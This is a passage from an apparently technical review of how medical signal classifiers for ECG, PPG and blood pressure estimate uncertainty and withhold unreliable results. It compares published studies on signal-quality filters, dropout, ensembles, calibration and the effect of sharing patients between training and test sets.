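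The researchers compared two detectors trained on real PPG from 34 patients in cardiac rehabilitation. A convolutional network received the raw waveform, while a small network received seven measures of pulse irregularity and a signal quality index, which measured the share of the recording in which the pulses matched a template. Conformal prediction at the 90% level gave each signal a set of possible answers, and the researchers counted a result as uncertain if the set contained both answers or neither.

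The table compares clean signals with signals that contained a 12-second artefact. The error rates follow from the published sensitivities and specificities, since half the signals had atrial fibrillation.

| Artefact | Raw waveform: wrong | Raw waveform: uncertain | Pulse features: wrong | Pulse features: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Poor skin contact | 16% | 4% | 23% | 26% |
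| Hand motion | 20% | 4% | 21% | 28% |
| Forearm motion | 25% | 4% | 21% | 30% |
| Sensor displacement | 39% | 6% | 25% | 34% |

When the sensor was displaced, the raw-waveform detector missed 60% of atrial fibrillation, yet only 6% of its results counted as uncertain. Withholding uncertain results removed 6 to 12% of its false alarms, compared with 36 to 64% for the detector that used pulse features. The pulse-feature detector also became more uncertain as the artefacts grew longer, while the raw-waveform detector's uncertainty hardly changed. With Monte Carlo dropout, the raw-waveform detector's entropy also depended less on artefact length than the pulse-feature detector's did.

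The contrast depends partly on the 90% level. At 95%, the raw-waveform detector was uncertain about 27% of clean signals and the other detector about only 2%, because the raw-waveform detector never gave atrial fibrillation a probability below 0.16. A risk-coverage curve would have avoided this dependence on a single level. Still, at the 90% level, the error rate more than tripled while the share of uncertain results stayed below 7%, which is a serious failure. Sološenko and colleagues suggest that the signal quality index may explain why the other detector's errors grew more gradually. The index may also have helped that detector's uncertainty respond to noise, since it gave the network a direct measure of how much of the signal was unusable.

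### Checks on the signal itself

A signal-quality filter does not depend on the diagnostic model's uncertainty, so it could have caught the displaced sensor even while the raw-waveform detector was confident. Some filters greatly improve estimates. In *Quality and Similarity Indicators for Video-Based Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Fusion* (2026), Gao and colleagues used a learned quality score to reduce the average error of video-based heart rate measurements from 22.13 to 2.75 beats per minute. *Self-Supervised and Topological Signal-Quality Assessment for Any PPG Device* (2025) presents a filter that removes about 24% of PPG windows, but it does not fully check whether later estimates improve.

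A quality index can also be insensitive to damage short of complete signal loss. In *CardioFusion-AI* (2026), a common index that compares each beat with a template fell only from 0.995 with no added degradation of the PPG to 0.952 at the most severe level. It dropped to 0.05 when the signal was missing, but 14% of the missing PPG signals and 27% of the missing ECGs still passed the index's check for a plausible and regular heart rate.

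The same recording can be good enough for one algorithm and too poor for another. In *Task- and Metric-Specific Signal Quality Indices for Medical Time Series*, Haidamous and Hoog Antink (2026) propose measuring quality by how easily noise changes a particular algorithm's output. Their method makes several copies of a recording, adds different weak noise to each, and runs the algorithm on them. The quality score is the worst agreement between any of these outputs and the output for the original recording. The score can be computed without labels, though choosing a threshold may require some.

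The score was tested on a program that finds the tall spike of each heartbeat in an ECG. In the recording with the lowest score, a human expert would have found the spikes easily, but the program marked other parts of the trace as extra beats, and its F1 score for that recording was only 0.62. The program's results were correct for the recordings that two conventional quality scores rated lowest.

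In ECGs from people with atrial fibrillation, the new score split the recordings into two groups, which a classifier labelled with 98.1% and 61.2% accuracy, a difference of 36.9 percentage points. The conventional scores produced differences of 2.3 and 8.6 points, although Haidamous and Hoog Antink had trained them on labelled data to predict the classifier's performance. The new score therefore resembles a measure of the model's own uncertainty more than a separate filter, and like such measures, it requires running the model many times.

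### Filters against dropout and ensembles

Energy use matters in a patch or watch with a small battery. In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles with filters that run before the classifier, and measured the energy each used on a microcontroller. Ibrahim and Meijer work for NXP, which makes the microcontroller.

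The filter they favoured is deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD). A network φ turns each recording into a point in a space of many dimensions, and training moves the points for acceptable recordings towards a fixed centre c. The score for a new recording is its squared distance from that centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the recording without running the classifier. Training the filter requires no examples of bad signals. *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group had chosen this filter after comparing six types. All six detected naturally noisy ECGs well (AUROC 0.957 to 0.992) but detected unfamiliar diseases only moderately or poorly (0.518 to 0.811). Placing Deep SVDD before a classifier raised the share of correct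 decisions by up to 21.0 percentage points, and the best results came from rejecting 20 to 40% of recordings.

For the 2026 comparison, the researchers used PTB-XL, whose labels cover normal ECGs and four groups of disease. In each of four experiments, they removed every recording with one disease from the training data but left that disease in the test data. They also added electrode-motion noise from the stress test database to about 16.5% of the test recordings, covering one to ten seconds of each ten-second recording. They took the share of noisy recordings and the range of noise strengths from BUT QDB, a collection of ECGs recorded during daily activities, in which experts had marked the unusable stretches.

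The system was supposed to reject any recording with the missing disease, added noise or both. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the system rejected such a recording, or if it accepted a suitable one and got all four remaining labels right. With a small classifier, the Deep SVDD filter raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points compared with the same classifier without rejection. The table gives the highest share of correct decisions each method reached and, in brackets, the energy it used per recording on the chip's ordinary processor.

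| Disease missing from training | Filter, then classifier | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) | 65.0% (6.99 mJ) | 60.1% (52.53 mJ) | 63.0% (17.51 mJ) |
| Conduction disturbance | 65.1% (6.76 mJ) | 60.9% (52.53 mJ) | 63.3% (17.51 mJ) |
| ST/T change (abnormal recovery after each beat) | 61.6% (5.43 mJ) | 62.8% (52.53 mJ) | 62.4% (8.76 mJ) |
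| Myocardial infarction | 62.6% (1.93 mJ) | 62.5% (52.53 mJ) | 61.6% (8.76 mJ) |

The energy difference follows from the order of the steps. If the filter uses energy E_f, one classifier pass uses E_c, and the filter rejects a share r of the recordings, then

energy with the filter = E_f + (1 − r)E_c

energy with dropout = K E_c

where K is the number of passes, here 30. For an ensemble, K is the number of networks. Dropout and ensembles must finish every pass before they can reject anything, so rejection saves them no energy. One pass of the small classifier uses about 1.75 mJ, which means that the filter costs more than a classifier with no rejection at all. Its advantage is only over methods that run the classifier repeatedly. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test uncertainty methods that need a single pass.

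Dropout was slightly better in some conditions. It made the most correct decisions when ST/T changes were the missing disease, although its lead of 1.2 points is within the variation between training runs. It also ranked recordings with that disease better than Deep SVDD did, with a best AUROC of 0.740 against 0.665, and did the same for myocardial infarction, with 0.706 against 0.673. The chip's neural accelerator reduced the energy use of one dropout version from 52.53 to 3.85 mJ. On that accelerator, with an energy limit of 10 or 100 mJ per recording, dropout had a higher average AUROC for missing diseases than Deep SVDD, at 0.703 against 0.700. With a limit of 1 mJ, Deep SVDD led because dropout needed too much energy to run.

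All of these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the models and rejection thresholds that did best on the test data. The definition of a correct decision also inflates the gain over no rejection. A classifier that never rejects is marked wrong on every recording it should have rejected, even if its diagnosis was correct. The same definition puts classifier uncertainty at a disadvantage. If noise affects only one second of a ten-second recording, the classifier may be correct and justifiably confident, but accepting the recording still counts as a mistake.

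The uncertainty measure may also have been a disadvantage. Ibrahim and colleagues rejected recordings by mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, which can be zero even when noise hides the heartbeat completely. They chose it because it detected anomalies better than entropy in preliminary tests. It may be better for missing diseases but not for noise, and the shares of correct decisions combine the two, so they don't show whether this is the case.

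Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the filters on naturally noisy recordings, which came from BUT QDB. The five filter types that fitted on the chip reached AUROCs from 0.970 to 0.990. The team could not test dropout or ensembles on this dataset because removing the unusable recordings from training left only one category, so a classifier had nothing to learn. The result is good evidence that a filter can detect severely damaged ECGs, though it comes from only 18 long recordings. It does not show whether a classifier's uncertainty rises when real noise makes it wrong.

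### Estimating the risk of a repaired signal

Instead of rejecting a noisy recording at once, a system can try to repair it and then estimate how far to trust the result. Kamel and Nadeem (2026), in *TrustFlow-ECG*, trained one network to restore noisy ECGs and a second to predict how bad each restoration would be. The second network receives the noisy signal, the restored signal and the difference between them. During training, its target was a risk score calculated from the clean original:

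risk = RMSE + 0.5 × (average error in the slope of the trace) + 0.1 × (1 − F1) + 0.01 × (heart-rate error, capped at 30 beats/min)

The F1 score measures how well the heartbeats found in the restored signal match those in the original. The network therefore learns to predict error directly.

The main test added five types of noise, at 0 to 20 dB, to held-out ECG recordings from eight people, which gave 4,000 ten-second windows. The rank correlation between predicted and true risk was 0.86. Ranking the windows by their actual signal-to-noise ratio gave only 0.46, so the strength of the noise is a poor guide to its effect on the signal. A predictor given only the restored signal reached 0.32, compared with 0.75 for one given only the noisy signal. Restoration can evidently produce a plausible trace that shows little sign of its errors.

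Withholding the riskiest 20% of windows lowered the average heart-rate error from 6.26 to 4.88 beats per minute. Kamel and Nadeem report averages for the windows that remain at several levels of coverage, and subtracting one total from the next gives the error within each band:

| Windows, sorted by predicted risk | Average heart-rate error (beats/min) |
|---|---|
| Lowest 70% | 4.4 |
| Next 10% | 8.6 |
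| Next 10% | 9.6 |
| Next 5% | 13.4 |
| Highest 5% | 14.6 |

The error rises in every band, which is stronger evidence than a falling cumulative average. But this evidence comes from only eight recordings, and the published intervals are calculated as if all 4,000 windows were independent.

The ranking transferred fairly well to 387 recordings from PTB-XL, where the rank correlation was 0.75 without retraining. Withholding the riskiest fifth lowered the heart-rate error from 10.48 to 9.34 beats per minute, which is still a large error for the windows that the system would show. These recordings came from a new source, but the researchers added the same kinds of noise to them, so the risk predictor was not tested on unfamiliar artefacts. Kamel and Nadeem leave naturally noisy ambulatory ECGs to future work because these have no clean original from which to calculate the true risk. Similarly,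 for PPG, *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis* (2026) reports that a classifier was more often wrong about denoised signals when its entropy was high.

### Clean signals that mislead

Filtering or restoring a signal cannot help when the signal is already clean and the model's output is still wrong. Farahani, Cao and Rahmani (2026), in *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough*, describe a possible example in stress detection. They used WESAD, a set of wristband recordings from 15 people who relaxed, watched amusing videos, meditated and went through a stressful task. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each minute as stress or no stress from PPG, skin conductance and skin temperature. They tested it on each person after training it on the other 14.

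The average accuracy was 93.0%, but the classifier missed every stress window for Subject 14. This subject's skin conductance and PPG stopped varying together near the start of the stressful task, which was unusual, although no samples were missing and the intervals between heartbeats were plausible.

Farahani and colleagues built a monitor to detect such cases before classification. It measures how closely skin conductance, heart rate and temperature vary together, and compares the result with that person's own windows without stress. If K of those windows form the reference, the score for a new window is

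p = (1 + number of reference windows at least as far from the average) / (K + 1)

The system withholds the classification if p is below 0.05. With 75 reference windows, this happens when no more than two are as unusual as the new window.

The monitor withheld only three of Subject 14's 21 stress windows, and the classifier got the other 18 wrong. Across the 15 people, accuracy was lower where the relation between the signals was more unusual, with a correlation of −0.61. Without Subject 14, the correlation was 0.19, so the result depends on one person. In a second dataset of 35 people, the correlation was −0.41, but the researchers had chosen different settings for each dataset after trying several. Swapping the settings between the two datasets made both correlations positive.

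Rejecting windows by the classifier's own confidence removed more false alarms than the monitor did at the same coverage. In WESAD, false alarms fell from 29 to 25 with classifier confidence and to 27 with the monitor. In the second dataset, they fell from 94 to 71 with confidence and to 92 with the monitor. One reason may be that the monitor's reference contains no stress. If stress itself changes the relation between the signals, the monitor would tend to withhold the windows that the device is meant to detect.

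Farahani and colleagues could not rule out an artefact in Subject 14's signals, although they were described as clean, because the skin conductance and temperature values were coarse and the wrist moved more than in most other participants. The case illustrates how a recording can pass basic checks and still mislead a classifier, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Combining the two checks

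A signal filter and the model's uncertainty are worth combining when a device is likely to record both damaged signals and clean ones that are hard to interpret, as a wearable does. Farahani and colleagues also recommend using their monitor alongside classifier uncertainty.

Sološenko and colleagues suggest using the pulse-feature detector by default and switching to the raw-waveform detector when the first is uncertain and artefacts fill much of the signal. Their results support this for poor skin contact, where the raw-waveform detector made fewer errors. But with a displaced sensor, the raw-waveform detector was wrong 39% of the time, compared with 25% for the pulse-feature detector. Withholding the result would then be safer than switching, which would replace an uncertain answer with a confident but less accurate one.

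A filter can also pay for itself if the uncertainty method is expensive. Adding a filter to dropout or an ensemble saves energy when

E_f < r K E_c

that is, when the filter uses less energy than the repeated classifier passes it avoids. In Ibrahim and colleagues' myocardial infarction experiment, the filter used about 0.8 mJ and rejected 35% of recordings, which would save about 3.1 mJ of the ensemble's 8.76. In the hypertrophy experiment, the filter used about 5.6 mJ and would save only 3.9, so the combination would use more energy than the ensemble alone. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test such a combination, so its accuracy is unknown.

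To test whether rejecting results by the classifier's uncertainty adds anything to the signal filter, researchers can draw the risk-coverage curve only for the recordings that the filter accepts. If that curve is flat, the classifier's uncertainty was mostly detecting the same bad signals as the filter, and using both would withhold more results without making the remaining ones more accurate.

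## Results on held-out recordings from real patients

Artificial noise may not resemble real noise, so many researchers test rejection on ordinary patient recordings kept out of training. De Jong and colleagues reviewed 53 biosignal papers, of which 18 (34%) use uncertainty to reject difficult samples. The search terms included ECG and EEG but not PPG, so the count leaves out much of the work on wearables. Only a few of the papers estimate continuous quantities such as blood pressure.

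The usual check is to set an uncertainty threshold and see whether accuracy rises as coverage falls. The review cites six papers that did this, three of which tried only one threshold. Other papers use AUROC to measure how well uncertainty identifies wrong answers. Results from a single threshold can be impossible to interpret. In one study of epileptic activity in sleep EEGs, a Bayesian method was up to one percentage point more accurate than an ordinary network, but it also rejected up to 15 percentage points more samples. The ordinary network might have gained as much accuracy by rejecting the same share.

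De Jong and colleagues consider it well established that rejection brings some benefit, and they urge researchers to compare methods instead. But some benefit is easy to achieve, because any uncertainty measure that ranks errors even slightly better than chance will raise accuracy. One exception is a method for classifying heart rhythms that measures uncertainty by how far a classifier disagrees with the most similar training examples. With some ways of compressing the data, its precision did not rise steadily as this uncertainty fell.

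### Blood pressure and overlapping patients

An early positive result for blood pressure comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Monitoring of Blood Pressure with Evidential Regression*. Evidential regression needs only one pass through one network, which outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, for each moment of the pressure waveform:

estimate = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

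epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which acts like the number of similar examples behind the estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg and ν is 4, the epistemic standard deviation is 5 mmHg. De Jong and colleagues caution that this variance does not faithfully represent epistemic uncertainty, but it may still rank errors well.

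Kim and colleagues used PPG and arterial pressure from MIMIC II, a public collection of intensive-care recordings. They withheld the 20% of test segments with the highest epistemic variance. The average systolic error fell from 3.098 to 2.432 mmHg, and the average diastolic error from 1.756 to 1.288 mmHg. The systolic error of the withheld segments follows from these figures:

(3.098 − 0.8 × 2.432) / 0.2 = 5.8 mmHg

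Errors in the withheld estimates were therefore about 2.4 times as large as errors in the others, which is a clear separation. But Kim and colleagues tried only one threshold and do not report how many of the largest errors remained after rejection. Before rejection, almost 5% of systolic estimates were wrong by more than 15 mmHg.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to new patients. The paper describes the split only by duration, with 250 hours for training, 27.8 for validation and 75.7 for testing. It does not state that each patient's recordings were kept in a single set, so the same people may appear in both training and test data. The published margin of error for the systolic figure, ±0.034 mmHg, is about what you would get by treating all of the roughly 136,000 two-second test segments as independent, although the paper lists only 942 subjects.

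The shape of a pulse depends on the person's arteries as well as on the pressure, so results can be misleading when the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. A network trained on some of a patient's recordings can learn to associate that patient's pulse shape with their usual pressure. It will then do well on the patient's other recordings without having learned much about how pressure affects the pulse. Overlap can also make the uncertainty estimates look more reliable than they are, because a model is most likely to be wrong while reporting low uncertainty on people unlike anyone in its training data, and overlap removes those people from the test.

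In some studies, the training and test sets almost certainly share patients. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Prediction With Long Short-term Memory Using Unit-Wise Batch Standardization*, trained a heartbeat classifier with a second output used to accept or reject each beat. When the target was to accept 95% of beats, the error rate among accepted beats was 19.7%, and when the target was 85%, it was 15.9%. The beats came from 47 people in a public collection of arrhythmia recordings. Nam and colleagues drew 800 beats of each of four types and randomly assigned 80% of all the beats to training. If a patient supplies ten beats, the chance that a given test beat has no other beat from that patient in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, because the other nine must all be in the test set too.

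Some blood-pressure devices require each user to take a few cuff readings first, so a test that includes patients from the training data may suit them. The result is misleading when researchers present it as accuracy for patients who were not in the training data.

### Pulse detection during cardiac arrest

In *Deep Neural Networks for ECG-Based Pulse Detection during Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Elola, Aramendi and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect a pulse from five seconds of ECG recorded through the defibrillator's pads. During a cardiac arrest, the heart can show organised electrical activity without pumping enough blood to produce a pulse. Rescuers find it hard to tell by touch whether there is a pulse, and long checks interrupt chest compressions. The researchers trained the network on 3,038 segments from 223 patients and tested it on 876 segments from 56 other patients.

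For each test segment, Elola and colleagues ran the network 100 times with dropout switched on and a little random noise added to the ECG, and used the variance of the 100 probabilities as the uncertainty. They set the thresholds on the training patients, as a manufacturer would have to, and applied them to the test patients. With the threshold meant to let the network answer 80% of cases, it answered 78.5%, so coverage was close to the target. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the two columns before it.

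| Test segments answered | Pulse correctly detected | Absence of pulse correctly detected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.1% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| 98.1% | 96.3% | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| 95.4% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| 89.6% | 96.6% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| 78.5% | 100% | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Balanced accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points, but the two kinds of error did not fall equally. Elola and colleagues point out that a false report of a pulse may lead a rescuer to stop life-saving compressions. Withholding a tenth of the answers lowered this error only from 7.1% to 6.8% of pulseless segments, and withholding a fifth lowered it to 4.8%. Missed pulses disappeared, although that error is less dangerous because the rescuer continues compressions.

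The test set was also small, with 29 patients who had a pulse and 27 who did not. The researchers weighted patients equally, so the gain in detected pulses corresponds to the errors of about 1.7 patients, and the gain for absent pulses to those of about 0.6. A different set of 56 patients could easily have given a much larger or smaller benefit, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

The variance of the probabilities is a questionable measure for deciding which measurements to reject. Like mutual information, it reflects only disagreement between passes, so it is zero if every pass gives a probability of 0.5, even though the average probability would show that the model is uncertain. De Jong and colleagues found only one paper that compared variance with average probability for rejection. In that paper, using the average probability improved accuracy more on several datasets.

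### ECGs that physicians could not read

A model's uncertainty can also be compared with an expert's judgement of whether a recording is usable. Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, using ECGs from an intensive care unit in Kingston, Ontario. They drew one ten-second segment at random from each of 984 patients. Critical-care physicians labelled the rhythm and could abstain when unable to identify it.

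The physicians found a normal (sinus) rhythm in 746 segments and atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter in 123. They abstained on 87, 85 of them because the trace was too noisy or unclear. In a separate round, a physician marked 263 segments as noisy because artefacts or baseline drift affected at least a quarter of the recording. Many noisy ECGs were therefore still readable, so physicians' abstentions are a better sign than noise alone that a system should withhold its answer.

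Chen and colleagues had no physician-labelled ECGs from the Kingston unit for training, so they trained a network on a public collection of diagnostic ECGs and used it to label 84,614 segments from the unit. They then trained two more networks on those labels, and for one of them they repeatedly discarded labels that were probably wrong. To measure uncertainty, they ran each network many times with dropout, with a random 10% of the signal hidden, or with both, and took the standard deviation of the resulting probabilities.

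All three networks were more uncertain about noisy segments than about clean ones (p < 2 × 10⁻⁹), and more uncertain about segments on which physicians had abstained than about readable ones. When the researchers hid parts of the signal, the second difference was significant for every network (p < 0.0005). The result was apparently weaker with dropout, alone or in combination. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but uncertainty then seems to have separated abstentions only from normal rhythms, not from atrial fibrillation. If so, a threshold strict enough to withhold the unreadable ECGs would also withhold many results for patients with atrial fibrillation, whom the detector is meant to find.

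A p-value can be small even when the groups overlap heavily. With 87 abstentions and 869 readable segments, p falls below 0.0005 once the abstention has the higher uncertainty in about 61% of random pairs of an abstention and a readable segment. At that level of separation, if both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 10% of readable segments would catch only about 19% of abstentions. The actual separation may be much better, but Chen and colleagues only plot the distributions and do not report the share of abstentions that any threshold would catch.

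The study also has no risk-coverage curve. The abstentions could not have contributed to one, because the network's errors can't be counted on segments whose true rhythm is unknown. The study therefore provides evidence that uncertainty agrees with human judgement, but not that the uncertain answers were wrong. Some indirect evidence on errors comes from the expected calibration error of the two networks trained on Kingston data, which was 0.16 to 0.20 on noisy segments, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 over the whole test set. Part of the increase may come from the smaller number of segments, but the stated probabilities were probably less trustworthy where the signal was bad, even though the uncertainty had risen.

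The training and test sets share patients in this study too, because the training segments came from the whole group of 1,043 patients. But this overlap cannot explain the main result, because the network that supplied the labels was trained only on the public collection, and its uncertainty was also higher for noisy segments and for abstentions.

### Eight techniques on the same recordings

Bench and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, covering eight techniques, two network designs and three tasks based on PPG. Their baseline was a single network that predicts its own variance. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and quantile regression, which predicts the limits of an interval directly. The other four techniques adjust a trained model's output: temperature scaling, isotonic regression, conformal prediction and Venn-ABERS prediction, a method related to conformal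 prediction that gives a range for each probability.

The atrial fibrillation (AF) experiment used 25-second wrist recordings, and no person's data appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives the larger network's expected calibration error for all test segments, and separately for those without and with AF.

| Technique | All segments | Without AF | With AF | AF segments classified correctly |
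|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.098 | 0.042 | 0.193 | 64% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.139 | 69% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.186 | 61% |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 61% |
| Ensemble, isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 46% |
| Venn-ABERS | 0.055 | 0.209 | 0.247 | 52% |

Isotonic regression gave the ensemble the best calibration overall and the worst for segments with AF. It also reduced the share of AF segments that the ensemble classified correctly from 61% to 46%. Bench and colleagues conclude that the techniques favour overall reliability and the more common class, and that a clinic might prefer a method with worse overall figures.

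The drop in accuracy is a real drawback, but the calibration figures for each class need careful interpretation, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would do badly on them. Suppose it gives 100 segments a 30% probability of AF, and 30 of them do have AF. It answers "no AF" for all 100 with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 times, so its overall accuracy matches its confidence. But it is right on all 70 segments without AF, where accuracy exceeds confidence by 0.3, and wrong on all 30 with AF, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.7. A large error within each class therefore arises partly because the diagnosis isn't known in advance. The test set also included only 19 people with AF and five without, so the ensemble's excellent figure of 0.013 for segments without AF comes from just five people.

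The blood-pressure tasks use recordings from VitalDB, the collection on which Manduchi and colleagues tested their simulator-trained model. In one of Bench and colleagues' two tasks, all 1,293 patients appear in both the training and test sets, while in the other, the 144 test patients appear only in the test set. Comparing the two tasks shows how patient overlap affects the results. The table gives the larger network's results for systolic pressure.

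| Technique | Error, shared patients (mmHg) | ENCE, shared patients | Error, new patients (mmHg) | ENCE, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 9.28 | 0.133 | 12.41 | 0.109 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.38 | 0.062 | 12.54 | 0.058 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.64 | 0.103 | 12.32 | 0.041 |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 8.64 | 0.082 | 12.32 | 0.107 |
| Quantile regression | 9.38 | 0.139 | 12.59 | 0.099 |
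| Quantile regression, temperature scaling | 9.38 | 0.027 | 12.59 | 0.112 |
| Same guess for everyone (training median) | 14.91 | – | 14.87 | – |

The best technique had 44% less error than a constant guess when the training and test data shared patients, but the best reduction for new patients was 17%. Most of the apparent skill therefore depended on having data from the same people. Kim and colleagues used a different dataset and network, so this difference does not prove that their error of 3.1 mmHg comes from patient overlap, but it is a good reason not to expect such accuracy for new patients.

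The ranking of the techniques also changed. Quantile regression with temperature scaling had the lowest ENCE in the table for shared patients and the highest for new patients. Temperature scaling improved the ensemble slightly for shared patients but more than doubled its ENCE for new ones. Conformal prediction also failed on new patients. Intervals meant to contain 68% of the true pressures contained about 65% before the adjustment and 59% after it. For shared patients, the adjustment raised this from 66% to the intended 68%.

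Bench and colleagues suspect that the calibration patients differed too much from the test patients, and they draw no firm conclusions about the techniques on this task. Chance alone could produce such a difference, because the calibration segments came from only 45 people. If each patient's error is mostly a constant offset and the offsets follow a bell curve, the mean squared error of 45 patients varies by about √(2/45), or 21%, from one group to the next, which is about 10% in the standard deviation. After temperature scaling, the ensemble's interval coverage fell by as much as it would if every standard deviation shrank by about 9%.

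No technique was best in every comparison, partly because the measures assess different things. Over the whole atrial fibrillation test set, isotonic regression improved every measure of calibration except the UCE, which it made worse. Monte Carlo dropout gave the smallest errors for shared patients, but other techniques had a lower ENCE. Bench and colleagues used one setting for each technique, such as a dropout rate of 5% and an ensemble of five, and they note that other settings could change the ranking. For new patients, the two methods they rank highest, an ensemble of the smaller network and dropout in the larger one, did not differ significantly. A developer therefore has little reason to adopt a complicated technique without testing it against a simple one on patients like those who will use the device.

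Bench and colleagues tested no rejection thresholds and leave them to future work. The ensemble's ENCE of 0.041 for new patients means that, within bins of similar uncertainty, the typical error differed from the stated uncertainty by about 4% on average. If the bins' uncertainties differ from each other by much more than that, error must rise with uncertainty across most of them. However, a model that is almost equally uncertain about every patient can also have a low ENCE, and a model that barely improves on a constant guess may be close to this case. A risk-coverage curve for the 144 new patients would show whether error falls as the most uncertain measurements are rejected.

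Bench and colleagues also plotted each error against its predicted uncertainty, saw a wide scatter, and concluded that none of the methods was reliable for single measurements. The scatter is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because single errors vary widely even when the predicted uncertainties are perfect.

### Sources and signals missing from the test

Even when the training and test patients are different, their recordings can come from the same source. Elola and colleagues' ECGs all came from one model of defibrillator and one research centre in Dallas, and the VitalDB patients all had surgery at the same hospital. Good results on such data are evidence that uncertainty works for new patients from the same source, recorded with the same equipment. They provide little evidence about epistemic uncertainty, which should matter most when the equipment or the population changes.

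Many datasets also had their worst signals removed before testing. Nam and colleagues removed every beat labelled "unclassifiable", although a system that can decline to answer is meant for such cases. Elola and colleagues extracted segments only from pauses in chest compressions. This was reasonable because pulse checks take place during pauses, but the test could not show whether uncertainty rises when compressions corrupt the ECG. An algorithm then selected organised rhythms from these segments, and three engineers checked that the heartbeats were visible. Chen and colleagues kept unreadable segments when comparing uncertainties but had to leave them out when calculating accuracy.

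Removing bad signals can make rejection look less useful than it is, because it leaves fewer large errors to catch. It can also hide a dangerous failure. Suppose a device makes 1,000 recordings, of which 100 are unusable. A curated test contains only the other 900. The system withholds the most uncertain 180, and the remaining 720 estimates are wrong by 4 mmHg on average. In use, the device also receives the 100 unusable recordings, and the model is confident about half of them, with an average error of 20 mmHg. The average error of the displayed estimates is then

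(720 × 4 + 50 × 20) / 770 = 5.0 mmHg

The average rises by only a quarter, but one displayed number in 15 now comes from an unusable signal, which the curated test did not reveal. To detect this failure, researchers would have to count how many unusable recordings the system produces an output for. They could do this with Chen and colleagues' 87 abstentions, without knowing the true rhythm.

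## Results at new sites, on new devices and with unseen diseases

A hospital that installs a new monitor usually differs from the one that supplied the training data. Its patients may be older, its sensors may come from another maker, and some of its patients will have diseases absent from the training data. Epistemic uncertainty should rise in all these cases, so that the system withholds more estimates. Researchers test whether it rises enough by training a model on data from one source and applying it to data from others without retraining.

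### Blood pressure on four outside datasets

In May 2026, Moulaeifard and colleagues published such a test for blood pressure estimated from PPG. They trained their networks on 416,880 ten-second segments from 1,158 VitalDB patients, then tested them on 144 other VitalDB patients and on four external datasets. Sensors and UCI contain intensive-care recordings from 1,195 and 10,793 people respectively. BCG comes from a laboratory study of 40 mostly healthy people with an average age of 34. PPGBP contains 2.1-second recordings from 218 people with cardiovascular disease.

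The table compares a single network that predicts its own variance with an ensemble of five such networks. All values are for systolic pressure, in mmHg. The single-network values are medians over five training runs.

| Test data | Single network: average error | Single network: uncertainty | Ensemble: average error | Ensemble: epistemic uncertainty | Ensemble: total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
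| VitalDB | 12.83 | 10.92 | 12.33 | 3.96 | 11.59 |
| BCG | 13.59 | 11.13 | 12.76 | 6.21 | 12.62 |
| Sensors | 18.70 | 11.67 | 18.32 | 8.07 | 14.60 |
| UCI | 19.78 | 12.20 | 19.05 | 8.87 | 15.59 |
| PPGBP | 19.33 | 12.58 | 16.83 | 10.69 | 16.90 |

The single network's error was 51% higher on PPGBP than on VitalDB, but its uncertainty was only 15% higher. The network was already overconfident on VitalDB, where its average error exceeded the roughly 8.7 mmHg that a standard deviation of 10.92 mmHg would imply if errors followed a bell curve. On PPGBP, the error was nearly twice what the uncertainty implied.

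The ensemble did much better on PPGBP. Its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from disagreement among the five networks, rose from 3.96 to 10.69 mmHg. This raised total uncertainty by 46%, while error rose by 36%. The variances predicted by the individual networks rose much less. Monte Carlo dropout responded more weakly, with epistemic uncertainty rising only from 1.94 to 3.34 mmHg when 40% of the nodes were switched off.

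On the intensive-care datasets, however, even the ensemble's uncertainty rose less than its error. Its error was 49% higher on Sensors and 55% higher on UCI than on VitalDB, while its total uncertainty was only 26% and 35% higher. The ensemble's members disagreed most on PPGBP, yet its error there was lower than on either intensive-care dataset. Disagreement seems to have tracked how unusual the signals looked more closely than how wrong the estimates were. The PPGBP signals may have looked unusual because the segments were so short.

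On the PPGBP patients, the single network was about as inaccurate as a constant guess would be. The average systolic pressure is 115 mmHg in VitalDB and 128 mmHg in PPGBP, where the standard deviation is 20.5 mmHg. If the PPGBP pressures follow a bell curve, guessing 115 mmHg for every patient would be wrong by about 19.3 mmHg on average, which matches the network's error. A model no better than that guess should estimate its uncertainty at about 24 mmHg, the guess's root-mean-square error, but the network's estimate was about half that.

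A network's uncertainty also depends on chance in training. Across the five training runs, the interquartile range of the single network's uncertainty on VitalDB was 4.80 mmHg, almost three times the rise in uncertainty from VitalDB to PPGBP. Two networks with the same design and training data could therefore need quite different rejection thresholds.

### What happens to the threshold

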